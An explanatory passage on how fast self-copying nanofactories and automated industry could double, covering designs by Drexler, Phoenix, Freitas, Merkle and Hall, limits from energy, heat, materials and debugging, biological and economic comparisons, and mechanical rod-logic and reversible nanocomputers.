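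The mills have this advantage only because they are lighter. In both systems, each mechanism adds half a million atoms per second. A mill's belt moves at 5 millimetres a second past stations 10 nanometres apart, and an arm takes a millionth of a second to reach the workpiece and another to return for its next load. But a mill mechanism contains about 250,000 atoms, compared with 10 million in an arm. Drexler's own figures give a much smaller gap, with roughly three seconds for mills and five for arms. All these times in seconds cover only the machinery that places atoms. They leave out the limits that power and heat put on a whole factory, which may partly explain why Drexler's complete design takes an hour.

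Hall had earlier compared deliberately extreme cases, and his results vary much more. His simple arm also contains 10 million atoms, but it needs 10,000 tiny steps to place each atom, so it places only 100 a second and takes 28 hours to copy itself. His mill system runs its belts at 10 metres a second, 2,000 times faster than Freitas and Merkle's, and copies itself in two milliseconds. The two times differ by a factor of 50 million, mostly because Hall assumed very different speeds, which nobody has been able to test. Freitas and Merkle acknowledge that their results are also highly sensitive to such choices.

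Mills also have a drawback that copying times don't reflect, which is that each one makes a single kind of part. A factory of mills therefore needs a separate mill for every kind of part in every mill. Phoenix rejected mills for this reason, as nobody had worked out how many stations a complete set would need. A new arm can start on whatever job comes next, whereas a new mill can't be used until the rest of its production line is built. Arms are less stiff and would make more errors, but because they are programmable, they can more easily work around a fault. Using mills for common parts and arms for everything else seems most sensible, and Drexler chose this design.

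### Why a larger factory copies more slowly

In a convergent assembly design like Merkle's, a larger factory takes longer to copy itself. Doubling the factory's width multiplies its mass by eight, but the new final stage draws on only four of the old factories, so output rises fourfold. The factory therefore takes twice as long to produce its own mass. Copying time grows in proportion to the cube root of mass, so a factory a thousand times heavier takes ten times as long.

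*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports a proof by Hall that this cube-root law holds for any convergent factory in which each stage is an exact scale model of the next. The reproduction time of animals and plants grows more slowly, with the fourth root of their mass, so a thousandfold increase in mass lengthens it only 5.6 times. This is probably because of how their blood vessels and similar systems branch. Hall showed that a factory could in principle match this scaling if the lengths and widths of its channels shrank by different factors from one stage to the next, but he cautioned that nobody yet knew whether real assembly machinery could be designed this way.

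Neither law would slow growth much. If a one-kilogram factory copies itself in an hour, a single one-tonne factory would take ten hours under the cube-root law and 5.6 hours under the fourth-root law. A thousand separate one-kilogram factories, which together weigh a tonne, would still double every hour. The laws matter for anyone who wants one very large machine to make very large products. They matter less in Phoenix's design, where joining takes only seconds and the number of fabricators grows in proportion to the size of the product.

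### Forty doublings

Growing from a microgram of machinery to a tonne is a trillionfold increase, which takes 40 doublings. The growth would last 11 hours if each doubling took 1,000 seconds, 40 days if each took a day, and 40 years if each took a year. The table gives the same calculation for the designs above, assuming for simplicity that the copying time stays constant.

| Design | Calculated copying time | Time for 40 doublings |
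|---|---|---|
| Hall's mills | 2 milliseconds | 0.08 seconds |
| Freitas and Merkle's mills | 1 second | 40 seconds |
| Freitas and Merkle's arms | 40 seconds | 27 minutes |
| Drexler's assembler (1986) | 1,000 seconds | 11 hours |
| Drexler's nanofactory (1992) | 1 hour | 40 hours |
| Phoenix's nanofactory (2003) | 9–12 hours | 15–20 days |
| Hall's simple arm | 28 hours | 46 days |

The shortest times are implausible at this scale, because Hall's mill system would have to take in half a tonne of raw material in two milliseconds during its last doubling. But even the slowest design in the table would grow from a microgram to a tonne in under seven weeks. A forecast depends far more on the doubling time than on the starting mass, since starting with a nanogram instead of a microgram adds only ten doublings.

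### Building better machines before making more

Machines that can copy themselves don't have to keep doing so, and Hall worked out when they should stop and turn to the job their owner wants done. Suppose that the job is *J* times as big as building one machine. After *k* doublings there are 2^*k* machines to share it, so the total time, counted in copying times, is

*k* + *J* / 2^*k*

This is shortest when 2^*k* equals about 0.69 *J*. The machines should therefore multiply until their combined size is about 69 percent of the job's size, and then all work on it.

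The job may be to build a better machine. Hall imagined a series of designs, each 5.8 times as complex as the last but able to copy itself in half the time. In two doublings, one machine becomes four, which is 69 percent of 5.8, and the four then build one machine of the next design. The first round, which starts from Hall's simple arm, takes about 100 hours, the next takes 50, and the one after that 25. The total for any number of designs never exceeds about 200 hours, or a little over eight days, which Hall rounds to a week and a half. He called this "Zeno's Factory", after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve endless series of ever shorter steps.

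Hall calls the result "a true singularity" in a later Foresight Institute post, *Limited, expensive nanofactories*. He means a mathematical singularity, in which a quantity heads towards infinity at a fixed date, which ordinary doubling never does. He guesses that once factories became as complex as a desktop nanofactory, people would be within a month of replacing all of the Earth's infrastructure.

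Physical limits would end the series early. After 25 steps on Hall's assumptions, the machine would weigh about 2.4 kilograms and copy itself in three milliseconds, which would require about 800 kilograms of raw material every second. But Hall expected the designs to run out well before that. After the first ten rounds, only 12 minutes of the 200 hours remain, so designers would have to finish all the later designs by then, without testing any of those machines. He concluded that the time needed to design the series would determine how long the whole process takes. Zeno's Factory therefore explains how fast growth could be for someone who already has dozens of working designs, each nearly six times as complex as the last, but does not explain how to produce those designs.

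### Jones's objections and the replies

All these calculations assume that stiff, tiny machinery would work roughly as designed. The physicist Richard Jones doubts this. Jones (2008), in *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture*, accepted that the ribosome proves complex assembly at this scale is possible, but argued that cells succeed with soft machines suited to conditions very unlike those of ordinary engineering. Molecules constantly batter everything in a cell, parts bend and stretch at random, and surfaces that come close together stick. He thought rigid machines might work only in a narrow range of environments. If they needed low temperatures and a vacuum, he wrote, their economic importance would be "virtually nil". Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?* quotes these arguments at length, along with Jones's statement elsewhere that the approach probably breaks no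 physical law.

Much of this criticism concerns medical robots, which would have to survive in the warm, crowded water inside the body. A nanofactory would keep its moving parts sealed away from water. In *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, Freitas and Merkle (2008) said the robots' gears would be sealed away from it too. Jones replied to them in *Natural complexity, engineering simplicity*, on his blog Soft Machines, and several of his points also apply to factories.

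Thermal motion would also affect the parts inside a nanofactory. Jones argued that diamond parts a few nanometres across would be "rather floppy" at room temperature, because they shake a lot for their size. One reply in the LessWrong discussion *The hard limits of hard nanotech* is that microscopes have positioned their tips with atomic precision at room temperature for decades. This shows that heat doesn't always prevent precise positioning, but a microscope's tip sits on a large, solid instrument, while an assembler's arm would be flexible along its whole length.

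The surfaces of small diamond parts may also change shape. Jones cites simulations in which diamond particles 1.2 and 1.4 nanometres across rearrange their outer atoms even at low temperatures. Freitas and Merkle say that most tiny diamonds keep their structure if other atoms, such as hydrogen, cap the loose bonds on the surface. The LessWrong discussion mentions adamantane, a piece of diamond structure with ten carbon atoms capped by hydrogen, which can melt at 270 °C and crystallise again unharmed. Both sides may well be right, since the outcome depends on a part's exact size and shape, and designers would then have to check each part separately.

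Friction has a more direct effect on doubling times. Freitas and Merkle point to superlubricity, an effect seen in experiments, in which two crystal surfaces slide with very little friction because their rows of atoms don't line up. Jones agreed that it exists but noted that it depends on stiffness, and asked for simulations of whole mechanisms to show how much of their motion would turn into heat. Friction is already the largest item in Phoenix's energy budget. If it were much higher, the factory might still work, but it would have to run more slowly to stay cool, and every copying time in the table would increase.

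The objection that seems hardest to answer is that a nanofactory's inlets must let in a steady stream of the molecules it needs and keep out all others, since a stray molecule could react with a tool. A computer chip can work in a dusty office because only electrical signals pass through its casing. Jones had seen no convincing design for such an inlet. Phoenix argues that a machine able to grip a molecule by its shape can also sort it from others, and includes a final purification step without designing it.

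Jones's remark about cold and vacuum is less persuasive. In the comments under Soft Machines' *Coming soon (or not)*, the futurist Michael Anissimov replied that machines able to mass-produce solar cells and factories would pay for themselves even if they needed liquid helium. Jones countered that industrial processes that need extreme cold or a very hard vacuum are painful and expensive, and that cheaper liquid nitrogen would only halve the thermal vibrations. But a cold factory could still make products that work at room temperature, although each copy of the factory would need pumps and refrigerators too.

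Jones concedes that none of his objections proves impossibility, and Freitas and Merkle treat them as research problems on which nobody had yet done "intense research". In a later interview, Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use?*, Jones said that progress on three of his challenges seemed to have halted around 2008, and that he knew of no progress on two others. CBN's recent experiments test whether a tool can place atoms and don't involve gears, bearings or molecular inlets.

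## What would slow the doubling

The copying times in the last section come mainly from counting a machine's atoms and dividing by the rate at which its arms can place them. A growing population of factories would also have to find energy, shed heat, obtain the elements and parts it could not make, and correct mistakes in its designs. The need to build their own power supply would alone probably lengthen the factories' doubling time from half a day to several days or weeks. If they had to buy even one part, fast growth could end after a handful of doublings.

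### Energy

Suppose a factory uses *e* joules to build each kilogram and draws *p* watts for each kilogram of its own mass. It then needs at least

*T* = *e* / *p*

to build its own mass.

Phoenix allowed 500 megajoules, or 140 kilowatt-hours, per kilogram of product. The losses he itemised come to about 60 percent of this, and he rounded up to be safe. His 9.4-kilogram factory draws about 200 kilowatts, or 21 kilowatts per kilogram, so it needs at least 6.5 hours to build its own mass. Energy therefore doesn't slow this factory down, as long as it has an external power supply.

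Existing power supplies would soon limit the doubling. Humanity uses about 18 trillion watts, enough to run 90 million of Phoenix's factories. If the number of factories doubled every half day, one would become 90 million in about two weeks, after fewer than 27 doublings. Together they would weigh only 850,000 tonnes. To keep multiplying, they would have to build power stations as well as copies of themselves.

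In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, worked out how light a solar power station could be. Most of a normal solar panel's mass is there to help it survive decades outdoors. Binder's version only has to last a year, so it is a plastic film that machines roll out and staple to the ground. The film weighs about 100 grams per square metre and, at a sunny site, would deliver about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. One of Phoenix's factories would need 5,000 square metres of it, which weighs about 500 kilograms, more than fifty times as much as the factory.

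Counting the film as part of the machinery cuts the available power from 21 kilowatts per kilogram to about 0.4. The table shows the effect for three values of *e*. The 100-megajoule figure is Drexler's estimate for ordinary, fairly wasteful molecular manufacturing. The lowest value is roughly the energy needed to turn carbon dioxide into diamond. Both figures come from *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000).

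| Energy per kilogram built | Least copying time with bought power | Least copying time with its own solar film |
|---|---|---|
| 500 megajoules | 6.5 hours | 15 days |
| 100 megajoules | 1.3 hours | 3 days |
| 33 megajoules | 26 minutes | 23 hours |

Drexler has argued that nearly reversible chemistry could cut the waste to 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, though Freitas knew of no design that could do it. Even then, a factory that took its carbon from the air would still have to put about 33 megajoules into each kilogram of diamond. It could avoid this only by starting from energy-rich chemicals, which another plant would have used energy to make.

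A thinner film would shorten the times in the right-hand column in proportion. The layers that capture light can be less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick, and most of the film's mass is plastic for strength and protection, so molecular machines might well make something much lighter. But wiring and batteries add mass, and panels finished at sunset produce no power until sunrise. *The AI Industrial Explosion* concludes that a nanotechnology that stores power overnight and sends it across the country would take weeks to double. If it used power when and where it was generated, its energy needs alone would not rule out doubling in several days.

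Phoenix's fabricators would also use about twelve times as much energy to make the film as today's chemical industry, which could make it for about 41 megajoules per kilogram. A sensible nanofactory project would probably buy its plastic, at least at first, so its growth would depend on the chemical industry.

### Heat

Most of the energy that enters a factory leaves it as heat. Phoenix's factory would release 200 kilowatts through about three square metres of outer surface, so each square metre would give off about 60 times the heat of noon sunlight. Air can't carry that much heat away, so he planned to pump almost two litres of coolant through the factory every second, containing tiny capsules of ice that absorb heat as they melt. The channels are so narrow that he had to split the factory into eight slabs, each with its own coolant supply, to keep the pressure reasonable.

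Cooling one factory this way looks feasible, but cooling a large mass of them would be harder. Small machines shed heat easily because they have a lot of surface for their volume. The forum commenter lorentz manifold points out that they lose this advantage when they pile up, because the heat then has to escape through the surface of the pile. Drexler's tiny electric motors could in theory handle more than 10¹⁵ watts per cubic metre, but in a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *More energy*, he wrote that cooling presumably rules out running a whole cubic metre of them steadily at that power. A factory's performance therefore can't be calculated just by multiplying the figures for a single molecular machine.

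Ground-based solar power would add little heat to the planet as a whole, because most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. Foresight Institute's *Cool energy* calculates that energy use from this source could rise more than 3,000-fold without upsetting the Earth's heat balance. Land would run out sooner, since covering all of it with Binder's film would yield about 6,000 trillion watts, roughly eight doublings from today's consumption. The supply of land therefore limits how long the doubling can continue, but not how fast it happens.

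Freitas calculated the heat limit for an extreme case, in which free-living machines turn plants and other living matter into copies of themselves. He estimated that such a machine would need at least 70 million atoms and about 100 seconds to copy itself. On copying speed alone, one machine and its copies could use up the carbon in the biosphere in about two hours. But wind would need almost a month to carry them around the world from one place, and heat would slow them much more. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, the last doubling would release some 2.5 × 10²³ joules. To keep the Earth from warming by more than about 4 °C, the machines would have to spread that release over 20 months.

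This limit on growth applies to any fuel-powered replicator that needs a similar amount of energy to build copies. The early doublings can be very fast because the total mass is tiny. Once heat starts to limit growth, each doubling takes about twice as long as the one before. In one of Freitas's examples, which allows the Earth to become somewhat warmer, this slowdown begins when the machines weigh only 0.001 percent as much as all living things, about 17 doublings before they would weigh the same.

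### Scarce elements

The most detailed published designs for molecular gears and pumps contain other elements besides carbon. Freitas compared their composition with that of living matter and found that sulphur was the worst mismatch. Sulphur makes up 4 to 8 percent of the designs by weight, but only 0.2 percent of the human body. A machine that had to gather its sulphur from living things would take 19 to 41 times as long to copy itself, so a copying time of 1,000 seconds would become 5 to 11 hours. The need for nitrogen could make copying take up to 19 times as long.

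A factory with a supply of purified chemicals doesn't have this problem, and designers can often choose other elements. Phoenix's electric motors, for instance, could be made entirely of carbon and hydrogen. Designers have fewer choices for solar cells. The cells in Binder's film use small amounts of caesium and iodine, and building enough of them to supply about 100 trillion watts, less than three doublings from today's supply, would exhaust the known reserves of both. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and Binder expects cells without caesium to work. Tin would run short at about ten times that scale. Each shortage would force a redesign, which would take time, but none looks like a permanent barrier. Fossil fuels contain more than enough carbon to cover all the land on Earth with film.

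### Parts that a factory has to buy

Closure is the share of its own parts, energy and materials that a replicating system can supply for itself. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has pointed out that self-replication is a matter of degree. A system might make 25, 90 or 99 percent of itself and still need one expensive computer chip from outside.

Even a small share of imported parts can limit how fast the factories multiply. If the outside economy can supply one tonne of the missing parts each day, and those parts make up 1 percent of every new factory by weight, the factories can build at most 100 tonnes of new factories a day, however fast they assemble the rest.

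| Share the factories make themselves | Most they can build per tonne of bought parts | Doublings gained over buying everything |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 tonnes | 0.4 |
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 3.3 |
| 99% | 100 tonnes | 6.6 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 tonnes | 10 |

At half a day per doubling, going from 90 to 99.9 percent closure delays the limit by a little over three days. After that, output grows only as fast as the supply of bought parts. The economist Robin Hanson estimates in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* that the world economy now doubles about every 15 years. Chip production could certainly grow faster than that if nanofactory owners badly needed chips, but only as fast as chip plants could expand production.

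Ordinary robots already face a limit of this kind. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, the main component holding back production is the high-precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast spin into slow, accurate movement. Most other components are not limiting production. The supply of reducers caps humanoid robot production at roughly 500,000 a year, which is about 30 times current output, or five doublings. Epoch AI expects the cap to rise as suppliers respond.

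The faster a system copies itself, the closer to complete its closure has to be from the start, because there is less time to automate the tasks it can't yet do. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, considers an economy in which robots do everything except one task in 20. Production could grow 20-fold before it needed more human workers, and Binder argues that somebody would probably have automated the remaining tasks by then. That growth would take more than four years if production doubled every year, which is a reasonable time to solve the problem, but only about two days if it doubled every half a day.

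In Phoenix's design, the factory would make most of its own parts, including diamond computers and motors, but it would need outside supplies of purified feedstock, coolant and power. To keep doubling, the factories would also have to build the plants that provide these supplies, and nobody has calculated how long copying the whole system would take.

### Debugging

Yudkowsky found the assumptions in *Nanosystems* suitably cautious, except those about debugging. As he reads it, Drexler assumes that when a part fails, it fails immediately, visibly and without damaging anything else.

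Obviously defective copies would slow the growth very little. If one new machine in ten didn't work, each round of copying would multiply the population by 1.9 instead of 2. After 40 rounds there would be 13 percent as many working machines as planned, and three or four extra rounds would make up the loss. Wear would also matter little if machines lasted for more than a few copies. Machines that each made two copies and then broke would still multiply by 1.6 per round, and with ten copies each the slowdown would be negligible. If each made only one, the population would never grow.

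Hidden failures are much worse. A machine that seemed to be working but shed loose molecules could ruin its neighbours, and a slightly misshapen block might jam an assembly stage hours later. Such faults would be hard to notice in Phoenix's design, which uses few sensors and relies on every step going as predicted. It also sends the same instructions to all of its fabricators in every production run. These instructions would probably take up about 100 gigabytes, and a mistake in them would reach every fabricator at once. Spare fabricators, which protect against random damage, would not help if the design itself were bad.

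Yudkowsky thought that design would remain hard after manufacturing had become easy. Software can be copied for almost nothing, and programmers control every bit in a computer, yet it has taken millions of programmers to make software do what people want. Similarly, the owner of a nanofactory could copy any physical design within hours but would still need a design that works, and making more nanofactories would not supply one.

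Phoenix accepted that nobody can estimate how long debugging would take, though he hoped his simple design would keep it short. Debugging could easily take up most of the schedule. If each of the 60 designs on his 40-day route to a full factory needed a month of corrections, the route would take five years.

Making identical copies of a working factory would need no new debugging, so design would slow the first factory and each new product more than the doubling itself. AI has also weakened the comparison with software. Binder notes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Physical prototypes still take time to build and test, but design is probably the limit that has eased most since Yudkowsky wrote.

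### Living things as evidence

The fastest bacteria double in 15 to 20 minutes, but only with the right food, temperature and acidity, and not for long. A bacterium that doubled every 20 minutes for two days would leave descendants weighing thousands of times as much as the Earth. In the wild, food and space run out long before that, and a shortage of even one element can limit growth, as iron does for plankton in the open ocean. Life on Earth as a whole grows slowly. By Freitas's figures, it fixes about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ kilograms of carbon a year and contains about nine times as much, so it takes about nine years to produce its own mass. Much of that mass is in slow-growing trees.

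Some people argue that cells already copy themselves about as fast as physics allows, so machines could do little better. The energy formula gives this argument some support. Lorentz manifold estimates that organisms living on ready-made food use only about 1 megajoule per kilogram to grow, because they take in amino acids and other parts already made. Freitas puts the highest power density in biology at about a million watts per cubic metre, or roughly a kilowatt per kilogram. Dividing the energy by the power gives 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is almost exactly the doubling time of the fastest bacteria. Both inputs are rough, so the close match is partly luck, but it suggests that bacteria waste little of the power they have.

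A machine with more power could double faster. Freitas puts the power density of designed molecular machines at up to a billion watts per cubic metre, a thousand times the biological maximum, though they could use that much only with good cooling. A machine that had to make everything from carbon dioxide or rock would lose much of that advantage, because it would need tens of times more energy.

The usual reply is that evolution never optimised cells for manufacturing. Cells can't generate electricity for a grid or hold up a building, and evolution is a blind search that may have missed better designs. This is a fair point about the speed of making products, but a weaker one about the speed of copying, which natural selection has rewarded in bacteria for billions of years. A general-purpose factory would also need equipment that a bacterium doesn't, so it would have more to copy.

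Organisms that live on sunlight are the better comparison for a factory that powers itself. Duckweed, a tiny floating plant with no stem to build, doubles in 1.3 to 4.5 days, according to a study cited by lorentz manifold. The fastest algae, which are single cells and even thinner, double every couple of hours in good conditions. Duckweed's doubling time is close to the one to three days that the energy table's solar column lists for the kinds of chemistry that need less energy. Since duckweed uses entirely different materials, the agreement makes a doubling time of days more believable for a thin, sun-powered machine, but it doesn't support one of 17 minutes.

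Larger living things copy themselves more slowly because they have less power available per kilogram. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* shows that reproducing a kilogram of organism takes the same amount of energy whatever the organism's size. Freitas and Merkle recommend checking whether nanofactories follow the same pattern.

### Machine shops, chip plants and robot factories

Today's industry is the only artificial system that makes all of its own machinery, though it needs people to run it. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates each sector's payback time, the time it must run to produce enough output to replace its own equipment and all the equipment its suppliers use. The estimates use US government tables of what every industry buys from every other, and assume that robots replace the workers and that factories run at emergency levels.

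Machine shops take 19 days to produce as much of their own output as went into building them, and makers of machine tools take 29. The computing sector takes only 10, because building chip plants takes few chips, but that is not the time needed to build a plant. Measured by energy, a semiconductor plant has to run for about 235 days before the energy embodied in the materials passing through it equals the energy used to build it. Power generation takes 30 days today and oil and gas extraction 41, but power generation would be the slowest sector, at 1.6 years, if solar panels of the present kind supplied all the electricity. The whole economy grows more slowly than any one of its essential sectors could on its own.

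In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought estimated how fast robots could build more robots, using simpler methods. They assume today's physical technology and plenty of AI able to control it. Their preferred method compares what factories produce with what they are worth. US manufacturing adds about 48 cents of value a year for every dollar of its physical capital, so it would need about two years to produce its own worth. Better management by AI might cut this by a factor of two to four. Their second method asks how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its price. The simplest version gives five months, and corrections raise this to about a year. They conclude that the first doublings would take around a year each, although their appendix also says "a few years". The number of robots in the world most recently doubled over six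 years.

Davidson and Hadshar then expect doublings to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. From past cost trends, they estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. Extending this until robots used 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth gives final doubling times anywhere from a few days to less than a second. A range that wide mainly shows that the trend can't be extended that far, and the lower end would break the energy limit. Davidson and Hadshar instead rely on a comparison with animals. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so they settle on days or weeks as the fastest plausible doubling time for robots.

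Lorentz manifold's main objection is that animals eat food that other organisms have already made, whereas factories start from rock. Lorentz manifold replaces the animal comparison with a physical estimate, based on today's machines taking about 100 megajoules per kilogram to make and handling 1 to 10 watts per kilogram. The comment gives the result as "several months to a year", but dividing the numbers gives four months to three years. That still fits Forethought's figure for the first doublings, and it comes from entirely different data.

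Binder's estimate, the most detailed, covers 402 industries and gives the fastest rate at which they could all grow together if robots did the work and the economy reinvested all its output. Output would double in about a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. With solar power instead of fossil fuels, doubling would take closer to two years. If people consumed half of the output, it would take 20 months. Growth would be slower than any of these rates at first, because the robots and automated factories don't exist yet. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

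All of this depends on AI that can run factories without people, which Binder assumes and does not forecast. Averages over whole industries can also hide a shortage of one part, such as the reducer. When a reader suggested that chips might be the bottleneck, Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that they make up too little of the physical capital to matter much. But Binder had not investigated the question in detail and said a larger sector in the tables might be hiding the problem.

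Lighter, shorter-lived equipment could double much faster, even without nanotechnology. Binder's solar film, together with the power lines, batteries and factories needed to produce more of it, could double in ten days to a month, even if every delivery took up to 12 days. Binder got this estimate by asking the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 to design the lightest possible plant for each of 36 industrial steps. For example, an aluminium smelting pot that only had to last a year would make up for the energy used to build it in 16 days. These designs haven't been built, and existing industries mostly take longer, up to about three times as long in the examples given. The estimate covers only the energy system. Robots and chips have longer supply chains, and Binder thinks they could slow the doubling more.

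If ordinary machinery can double in weeks, a nanofactory that doubles in days is only a few times faster. Today's industry takes years to double, but the nanofactory's advantage over it would come largely from automation and light construction, which don't require atomic precision.

The table puts these figures together with three of the designs from the last section. The estimates for factories and robots assume full automation.

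| What doubles | Doubling or copying time | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest bacteria, ideal conditions | 15–20 minutes | Freitas | Measured |
| Free-floating assembler | 17 minutes | Drexler | Designed |
| Desktop nanofactory | 1 hour | Drexler | Designed |
| Fastest algae, good conditions | About 2 hours | *The AI Industrial Explosion* | Measured |
| Nanofactory with bought power | 9–12 hours | Phoenix | Designed |
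| Duckweed | 1.3–4.5 days | lorentz manifold | Measured |
| Phoenix's nanofactory making its own solar film | At least 15 days | Energy calculation above | Estimated |
| Lightweight solar grid and its factories | 10 days to a month | *The AI Industrial Explosion* | Designed |
| Rats, good conditions | About 6 weeks | *The Industrial Explosion* | Estimated |
| First robots that build robots | About 1 year | *The Industrial Explosion* | Estimated |
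| Automated US economy | About 1 year, or nearly 2 on solar power | Binder | Estimated |
| Robot production today | About 3 years | Epoch AI | Measured |
| World economy today | About 15 years | *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* | Measured |

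## How computers built by assemblers would work, and how much better they would be

Drexler's best-known design for a nanocomputer calculates with sliding rods that block one another, rather than with electronics. In theory, it would carry out about 17 million billion instructions per joule of energy. That is between 1,500 and 3 million times as much work per joule as a leading AI chip of 2025 does, depending on what counts as an operation. Transistors could probably improve a few hundredfold, which would close most of the 1,500-fold gap but very little of the 3-million-fold one.

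### How rod logic works

In the 1840s Thomas Fowler built a calculator out of sliding wooden rods. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, calls it the first known example of rod logic. Drexler's rods would be about a nanometre wide. His basic part is a crossing, where one rod lies at right angles to another and each has a knob near the meeting point. It works like this:

1. The clock, a set of parts that drives everything in rhythm, slides the first rod if its bit is 1 and leaves it in place if its bit is 0.
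2. In one position, the first rod's knob stands in the path of the second rod's knob. In the other, the path is clear.
3. The clock pulls on the second rod, which slides if it can.
4. The second rod's position is the result, and its other knobs block or free further rods.
5. The rods slide back in reverse order, returning most of the energy to the clock.

Suppose an output rod crosses two input rods, and each input rod blocks it unless that input is 1. The output rod can then move only when both inputs are 1. If a blocked output rod means 1 and a moved one means 0, the rods form a NAND gate, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 1. Designers can build any logic function from NAND gates alone.

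Drexler's processor design arranges the rods in grids. The rods slide in three rounds to compute a set of logic functions, and registers store the results and supply the inputs for the next computation. His benchmark processor has a million gates, 100,000 rods and 10,000 one-bit registers. It would fit in a cube 400 nanometres wide, so about 15 would fit in the volume of a typical bacterium. It would run a billion instructions a second on 60 billionths of a watt, or 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per instruction. Freitas calculates that a much simpler version, comparable to Intel's first microprocessor of 1971, could fit in a cube 33 nanometres wide.

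In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler expected electronic nanocomputers to be far faster than mechanical ones. Freitas explains that mechanical parts have to move whole atoms, which are thousands of times heavier than electrons, and that their signals travel at about the speed of sound. He estimates that electronic devices would be 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. Drexler chose moving parts because engineers can analyse rods and knobs with fairly ordinary mechanics, while electrons in such small structures are much harder to model. An appendix to *Nanosystems* discusses this style of reasoning, which tries to set a lower bound on what a future technology could do. If the calculations are right, assemblers could build computers at least as good as the mechanical designs, and probably better ones.

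Experimenters have made single mechanical parts on roughly this scale, but nobody has built a working rod-logic gate. In 1996 one group built a latch about 50 nanometres across and operated it with the tip of a microscope, and a group at IBM slid single C₆₀ molecules along a copper step like the beads of an abacus.

### The Landauer limit

Drexler's register shows why computers have to give off some heat. It stores a bit as the position of a small ball, which a barrier keeps in the left or right half of a compartment. To erase the bit, the machine lowers the barrier, and the ball wanders through the whole compartment. A rod on a spring then pushes the ball back into the left half.

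With the barrier down, the ball behaves like a gas with only one molecule. Its collisions push back against the rod with an average pressure of *kT*/*V*, where *V* is the volume it can move in. Squeezing it slowly into half the volume therefore takes

*W* = ∫ (*kT*/*V*) d*V* = *kT* ln 2

or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. This energy leaves the register as heat, and a cleverer mechanism would not help. Before the reset the ball could be in either half, and afterwards it can be in only one, so the register's entropy (a measure of how many states it could be in) falls by *k* ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of the surroundings has to rise by at least as much. This minimum is the Landauer limit, after the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer, and experiments have confirmed it.

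The Landauer limit accounts for much of the power that Drexler's processor would use. If all 10,000 registers erased a bit in every cycle, erasing would take at least 29 of the processor's 60 billionths of a watt. The million gates would use only about 13 billionths of a watt. Each gate would lose about 1.3 × 10⁻²³ joules per cycle, or 1/220 of the Landauer limit, which is possible because the gates don't erase any bits.

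### Reversible computing

Early computing theorists thought that every step of a calculation had to use about *kT* ln 2 of energy. Freitas credits Landauer with showing in 1961 that only erasing information requires this energy. A computer that never erased anything could in principle do any amount of computation with a given amount of energy.

Ordinary logic routinely erases information. A NAND gate has two inputs and one output, so an output of 1 could have come from any of three input pairs. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. The standard example is the Fredkin gate, which has three inputs and three outputs. The first bit passes through unchanged, and the other two swap places only if the first is 1. Running the outputs through the gate again restores the original inputs.

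This leaves the machine full of intermediate results that it can't simply delete. The usual remedy, which Charles Bennett of IBM worked out, is to finish the calculation, copy the answer and then run the calculation backwards, which undoes the intermediate results instead of erasing them. This takes roughly twice as many steps, and the machine needs enough memory to hold the intermediate results until they are undone.

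Reversible machines also have to run slowly. Friction in them rises with speed, so halving the speed halves the energy lost per operation and cuts each machine's power to a quarter. Four machines at half speed would therefore use the same power as one at full speed and do twice the work. Reversible computing suits an owner who can make processors cheaply and has plenty of space but limited electricity.

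### Links and joints

Merkle, Freitas and colleagues (2018) proposed a simpler kind of mechanical computer in *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints*. It consists only of stiff bars and the pivots that connect them, with no sliding rods, springs or gears.

Its main part, called a lock, consists of two frames joined by a connecting bar. Each frame has two upright bars of equal length, which pivot on a fixed base and carry a third bar across the top. A frame represents 0 when it stands straight and 1 when it leans over. It can move only if the connecting bar stays parallel to its uprights. When one frame leans, it tilts the connecting bar and jams the other frame, so the two can't both be 1 at once.

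The other part, called a balance, is a bar with a pivot at each end and one in the middle. Each end connects to a lock. When the clock pushes on the middle, the end at the jammed lock stays still and the other end moves, so the bits in the locks determine which end moves. Merkle and colleagues show how to make every standard logic gate, a Fredkin gate and memory from these two parts. If the clock runs backwards, the data flows backwards too. The design works at any size, and the researchers suggest testing it with 3D-printed bars on a pegboard.

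In the molecular version, the bars would be stiff carbon tubes and the pivots would be single chemical bonds. One lock would contain 120,695 atoms and take up about 6,000 cubic nanometres, nearly 400 times as much as one of Drexler's rod gates, but it would waste very little energy. Merkle and colleagues use simulations from *Evaluating the Friction of Rotary Joints in Molecular Machines* (Hogg, Moses and Allis, 2017) to calculate that each joint would lose 2.4 × 10⁻²⁷ joules per movement at 100 million movements a second. A whole lock would lose about ten times as much, which is about 1/120,000 of the Landauer limit.

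This figure covers only friction in the joints. Merkle and colleagues point out that neighbouring joints could affect one another and that the clock would have to store and return energy efficiently. In their deliberately cautious example, the moving half of a lock reaches 6.3 metres a second and has about 1.8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules of kinetic energy. To keep the clock's losses as low as those from friction, the machine would have to recover all but one part in 700,000 of that energy at every stroke. If the clock lost 1 percent, each movement would dissipate 7,000 times as much energy as friction alone, though still only a sixteenth of the Landauer limit. The design could probably beat that limit, by a margin that depends on the clock's efficiency.

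### How far transistors can go

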